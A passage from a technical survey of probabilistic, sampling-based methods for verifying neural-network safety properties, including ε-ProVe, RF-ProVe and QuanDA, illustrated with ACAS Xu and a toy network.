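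The problem is #P-complete, so it is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli (2023), in *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing*, give a rough example with five inputs and 12 splits per input. They count 5 × 2¹² = 20,480 boxes, which would take 28 hours at five seconds each. Their estimate is optimistic, because halving every piece of all five ranges 12 times would produce 2⁶⁰ boxes.

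They also describe CountingProVe, an approximate method that counts violations in only a small part of the domain. It repeatedly cuts the domain so that sampled violations fall evenly on both sides, counts the violations in one of the final parts exactly, and doubles that count once for each cut. Cutting the toy network's square at x₁ = 0.35 and then at x₂ = 0.6 divides the diamond into four equal triangles. Each has an area of 0.005, so multiplying by 4 gives the correct 2%. On a real network the cuts never balance perfectly, so the guarantee is only probabilistic, and the method still needs one exact count.

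Approximating the violation fraction is also hard if the error has to be small relative to the answer. An estimate within a factor of two has to distinguish a tiny fraction from zero, which is the original verification problem. Sampling easily gives an estimate within one percentage point, because that estimate doesn't have to tell a tiny fraction from zero.

### Mapping the safe area with ε-ProVe

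The share of random points that fail doesn't show where the violations are. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, introduced ε-ProVe, which divides the domain into boxes and uses random points to decide which are safe. Their algorithm first adds an output neuron that is negative when the property fails, and then works as follows:

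1. Take a box, starting with the whole domain, and run the network on 3,500 random points in it.
2. If all the points satisfy the property, label the box safe. If all of them violate it, label the box unsafe.
3. If the results are mixed, cut the box in two and test both parts with new points.
4. Stop when every box has a label or has reached a minimum size. Boxes without a label don't count as safe.

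The algorithm uses the lowest and highest sampled outputs as the box's output range. SobolBox does something similar, but ε-ProVe guarantees with 99.9% confidence that violations make up at most 0.5% of every box it labels safe.

For a single box, this takes 1,379 points. For 10,000 boxes at once, it takes about 3,250 points per box, because the number grows only with the logarithm of the number of boxes. Strictly, the calculation should count every box the algorithm tests, since each test is another chance to accept a bad box. Marzari and colleagues count only the labelled ones, but 3,500 points per box are enough for about 40,000 tests.

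A second guarantee concerns how much of the safe area the algorithm finds, but it is of no use for ACAS Xu. With a tolerance of 0.5% and five inputs, the theorem requires a minimum box width of more than 35% of each input's range. The result is useful only if the safe area consists of boxes at least three times that wide, which would be wider than the domain.

In practice, ε-ProVe finds most of the safe area. The table compares some of its results for P2 with the share of a million random points that passed:

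| Network | Boxes labelled safe | Share of domain in these boxes | Time | Random points that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2_1 | 2,462 | 97.47% | 26.9 s | 99.25% |
| 5_7 | 1,452 | 96.15% | 16.2 s | 97.2% |
| 4_9 | 601 | 99.62% | 4.3 s | 99.85% |
| 3_3 | 1 | 100% | 0.4 s | 100% |

The verifier VeriNet confirmed that P2 holds on network 3_3. On a network with two inputs, Marzari and colleagues also checked all 252 safe boxes with an exact counter. Only two contained violations, which made up less than 0.05% of each. Calculating that network's exact safe share took 210 minutes, while ε-ProVe took 0.3 seconds.

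The 0.5% tolerance is large compared with the violations on some of these networks. P2 fails on about 0.15% of network 4_9's domain, so the entire domain could be labeled "safe" without breaking the guarantee.

The random-point results also help explain why FANNet+'s 49-point grid found no violations in earlier experiments on any of 32 networks where P2 fails. The violation fractions for these networks range from 0.15% to 2.8% and average about 1.5%, so 49 random points per network would have found about 23 violations in total. The grid therefore missed the violations because of where its points lie, not because violations are too rare for a test of that size.

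Even at a violation fraction of 0.15%, 3,068 random points have a 99% chance of including a violation, and testing them takes about three milliseconds. FANNet+ needed a model checker to find violations on nearly all of these networks. The violation fractions are unknown for the six networks on which Reluplex found a violation and FANNet+ timed out, because none of them are among the 32 networks.

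### Fewer boxes and guaranteed ranges

ε-ProVe can produce thousands of boxes, which are hard for an engineer to interpret. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, address this with RF-ProVe. They run the network on 20,000 random points and train many shallow decision trees to separate acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones. Each tree divides the domain into boxes. Boxes that contain only acceptable points become candidates, and the algorithm keeps a candidate if 1,379 random points inside it also pass.

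The additional test is necessary because the trees select boxes that look safe. Without it, violations made up 3.43% of the result for the formation-flying task used to test PREMAP, compared with 0.3% with it. The algorithm skips the new points if a box already contains 1,379 training points. This weakens the guarantee because those points helped to select the box. The 99.9% confidence applies only to each box separately.

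The table shows the results for that task, with a target of 90% coverage, and for the vertical collision-avoidance system VCAS:

| Task | Method | Regions | Safe area covered | Violations in result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Formation | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
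| Formation | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.02% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Formation | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.08% | 0.3% | 66 s |

RF-ProVe is faster than PREMAP on both tasks, but only PREMAP proves that its regions contain no violations.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses samples only to guide a search for regions that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe. Adding up the probability of each kind gives a guaranteed range for the probability that the property holds. The method draws samples near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, uses them to build regression trees that divide the domain, and refines the most probable unsettled regions first. In the toy example with uniform inputs, interval bounds proved 15 boxes safe, or 93.75% of the square. A smaller square with sides of 0.1 fits inside the unsafe diamond,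 so at least 1% of the domain is unsafe. The probability that the property holds is therefore between 93.75% and 99%. Proving more regions safe or unsafe would narrow this range towards the true value of 98%.

Recurrent networks need a different error calculation because they carry an internal state from one step to the next. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a classifier of input histories to estimate what share of these states leads to a violation. The total error includes the classifier's errors as well as the usual sampling error. In one example, keeping the total error below 5% with 99.9% confidence takes about 10,400 histories to check the classifier and the same number to check the property.

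### QuanDA's estimates for ACAS Xu

*QuanDA* (Naseer, Hasan and Shafique, 2023), a sampling tool from the FANNet+ developers, estimates how likely a property is to hold. It was designed to avoid the assumption, common in earlier work, that a hidden neuron is equally likely to take any value in its range. The results show that this assumption is wrong for ACAS Xu, where some neurons in the first hidden layer output zero almost all the time even when the inputs are uniformly distributed.

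QuanDA uses interval arithmetic to calculate each neuron's range, then divides that range into five segments. It samples combinations of segments from one layer and records which segments the next layer's neurons reach. It weights these results by the probability of each input segment, then repeats the process for the next layer. Large layers have too many combinations, so the tool handles their neurons in groups. It runs the whole calculation many times and averages the results.

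Naseer's thesis gives estimates for P1, P2 and P4 on all 45 networks (its third property has the limits of P4). Some of them are far from what other methods found:

| Property and network | QuanDA's probability that the property holds | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| P1 on 1_1 | 0.01 | Proved for the whole domain |
| P2 on 3_3 | 0.42 | Proved for the whole domain |
| P2 on 2_7 | 0.01 | 97.35% of a million random points passed |
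| P4 on 3_1 | 0.40 | Proved for the whole domain |

On P1, the estimate is 0.01 or less for 41 of the 45 networks, although CORA proved the property on all of them. Reading the estimates as probabilities of a violation wouldn't resolve the conflict, because network 3_3 would then have a 42% chance of violating P2, when the correct figure is zero.

QuanDA's settings allow an error of 0.05 with 87% confidence, but Naseer notes that this limit applies to individual layers, not the final output. Hoeffding's inequality also covers only how close an average of repeated runs is to its expected value. If the method is biased, more runs will make the average converge on the wrong value.

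One likely source of such an error is that QuanDA passes on each neuron's probabilities but not how the neurons depend on each other. In the toy network, max(0, x₁ − 0.35) is zero for 35% of inputs and max(0, 0.35 − x₁) for the other 65%. Both are zero only at x₁ = 0.35, which has probability zero. If we treat them as independent, the probability that both are zero becomes 0.35 × 0.65 ≈ 23%. The same mistake for x₂ gives 24%, so all four neurons appear to be zero 5.5% of the time. When all four are zero, the output is 0.1, which is a violation, so the estimated violation fraction is at least 5.5% instead of 2%. In a network with six hidden layers, such errors can accumulate.

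Evaluating the full network on random inputs avoids the problem because every neuron receives values that actually occur together. With QuanDA's settings, Hoeffding's inequality requires 547 runs, which would take about 41 hours at the reported 4.5 minutes per run. Evaluating the network directly on 547 random inputs would take less than a millisecond and would estimate the violation fraction for the final output with the same error limit.

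### Why the number of inputs does not matter

The required sample size does not depend on the number of inputs. Each test either passes or fails, and the probability that all of them pass depends only on the share of the domain that fails. A bound of 0.01% therefore requires 46,050 points whether the network has two inputs or a million, although each evaluation of a larger network takes longer.

But with more inputs, a box that fills the same share of the volume can span much more of each input's range. A box that fills 0.01% of the domain spans 1% of each range with two inputs, 16% with five and 98.8% with 784. If a property failed exactly when all 784 pixels of an image were in the darker half of their range, the violation fraction would be 2⁻⁷⁸⁴. Random sampling would almost certainly never find such an image, even though anyone could easily make one deliberately.

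*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) applies sampling to networks that assign a class, such as "road" or "pedestrian", to every pixel of an image. The goal is to find which pixels keep their class when the image changes within given limits. Certifying each pixel separately works badly because the permitted error probabilities add up. With 0.1% permitted per pixel, the sum reaches 100% at 1,000 pixels.

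Conformal inference gives each sampled image a single score for how far the network's output departs from a simpler model's prediction. It ranks the scores of m samples from lowest to highest and uses the one in position ℓ as a limit. A new random image then stays within this limit with a probability above 1 − ε, and the confidence in that statement depends only on ε, ℓ and m. If ℓ equals m, the limit is the highest score and the confidence is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ, the same as in the sample-size formula. A lower position keeps one extreme image from setting the limit. For example, with 8,000 samples and the second-highest score as the limit, there is 99.7% confidence that at least 99.9% of new images stay within it.

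A limit covering every pixel at once can be too loose to be useful. An earlier version of the method trained a small ReLU network as the simpler model, which became impractical when many pixels could change. Hashemi and colleagues instead draw the smallest convex shape around a set of sampled outputs and enlarge it enough to cover nearly all new ones. This requires no extra training and allows changes across the whole image. In tests on street scenes and medical images, they report much tighter limits than earlier methods.

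The guarantee from Hashemi and colleagues applies to changes drawn at random from a chosen distribution, although they describe the changes as adversarial. An attacker would instead search for the exceptions. The hidden counterexamples in SoundnessBench show how small these exceptions can be, even with only 25 inputs.

### Violations too rare to sample

If a property fails on one input in a billion, random testing needs about 4.6 billion points for a 99% chance of finding a violation. Estimating that fraction to within about 10% requires around 100 violations, or about 100 billion points. Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli warn that sampling can miss very small violation fractions and so may be unsuitable for safety-critical robots.

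Multilevel splitting reduces the number of points by approaching the rare event in stages. Take the toy network and the property "y is at most 0.099", which fails on a diamond that covers two millionths of the square. About 13% of random points have an output above −0.156, and these lie in a much larger diamond around the same centre. Halving this diamond's width eight times leads to the violating region, and each smaller diamond contains a quarter of the area of the previous one. Multiplying the probabilities gives

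0.131 × (1/4)⁸ = 0.000002.

No single stage involves a rare event, so each needs only a few thousand points. Under ideal conditions, about 28,000 points in total give an error of about 10%, while direct sampling needs 50 million for the same error. In practice, the method generates the points in later stages by making small random moves from earlier points, so they are not independent and it needs more of them.

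The stages can also lead most points up a broader but harmless peak when the violation is on a narrow peak elsewhere. The estimate may then be far too low or even zero. A zero from this method doesn't support a bound the way 46,050 random points with no violations do.

Importance sampling instead draws more points from a suspicious region and gives each violation there less weight. In the original toy example, we could take half the points from the whole square and half from a box that surrounds the diamond and covers 4% of the square. Points in the box are 13 times as likely as under uniform sampling, so each violation there counts as 1/13. About 26% of the points violate the property, and 0.26 / 13 gives the correct violation rate of 2%. Because half the points come from the whole square, the method can also find violations outside the box.

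In *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, Mangal, Nori and Orso hypothesize that mathematical analysis of the network could help avoid redundant samples, but they report no experiments. One way is to sample only where a verifier has found no proof of safety. If it has proved 99% of the domain safe, 46,050 random points with no violations in the remaining 1% limit the violation fraction of the whole domain to one in a million. Sampling the whole domain would take 4.6 million points for the same bound.

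The benefit depends on how much of the domain the verifier can prove. If it leaves 10% unproven, testing only that part makes the bound just ten times tighter for the same number of points, provided they all pass.
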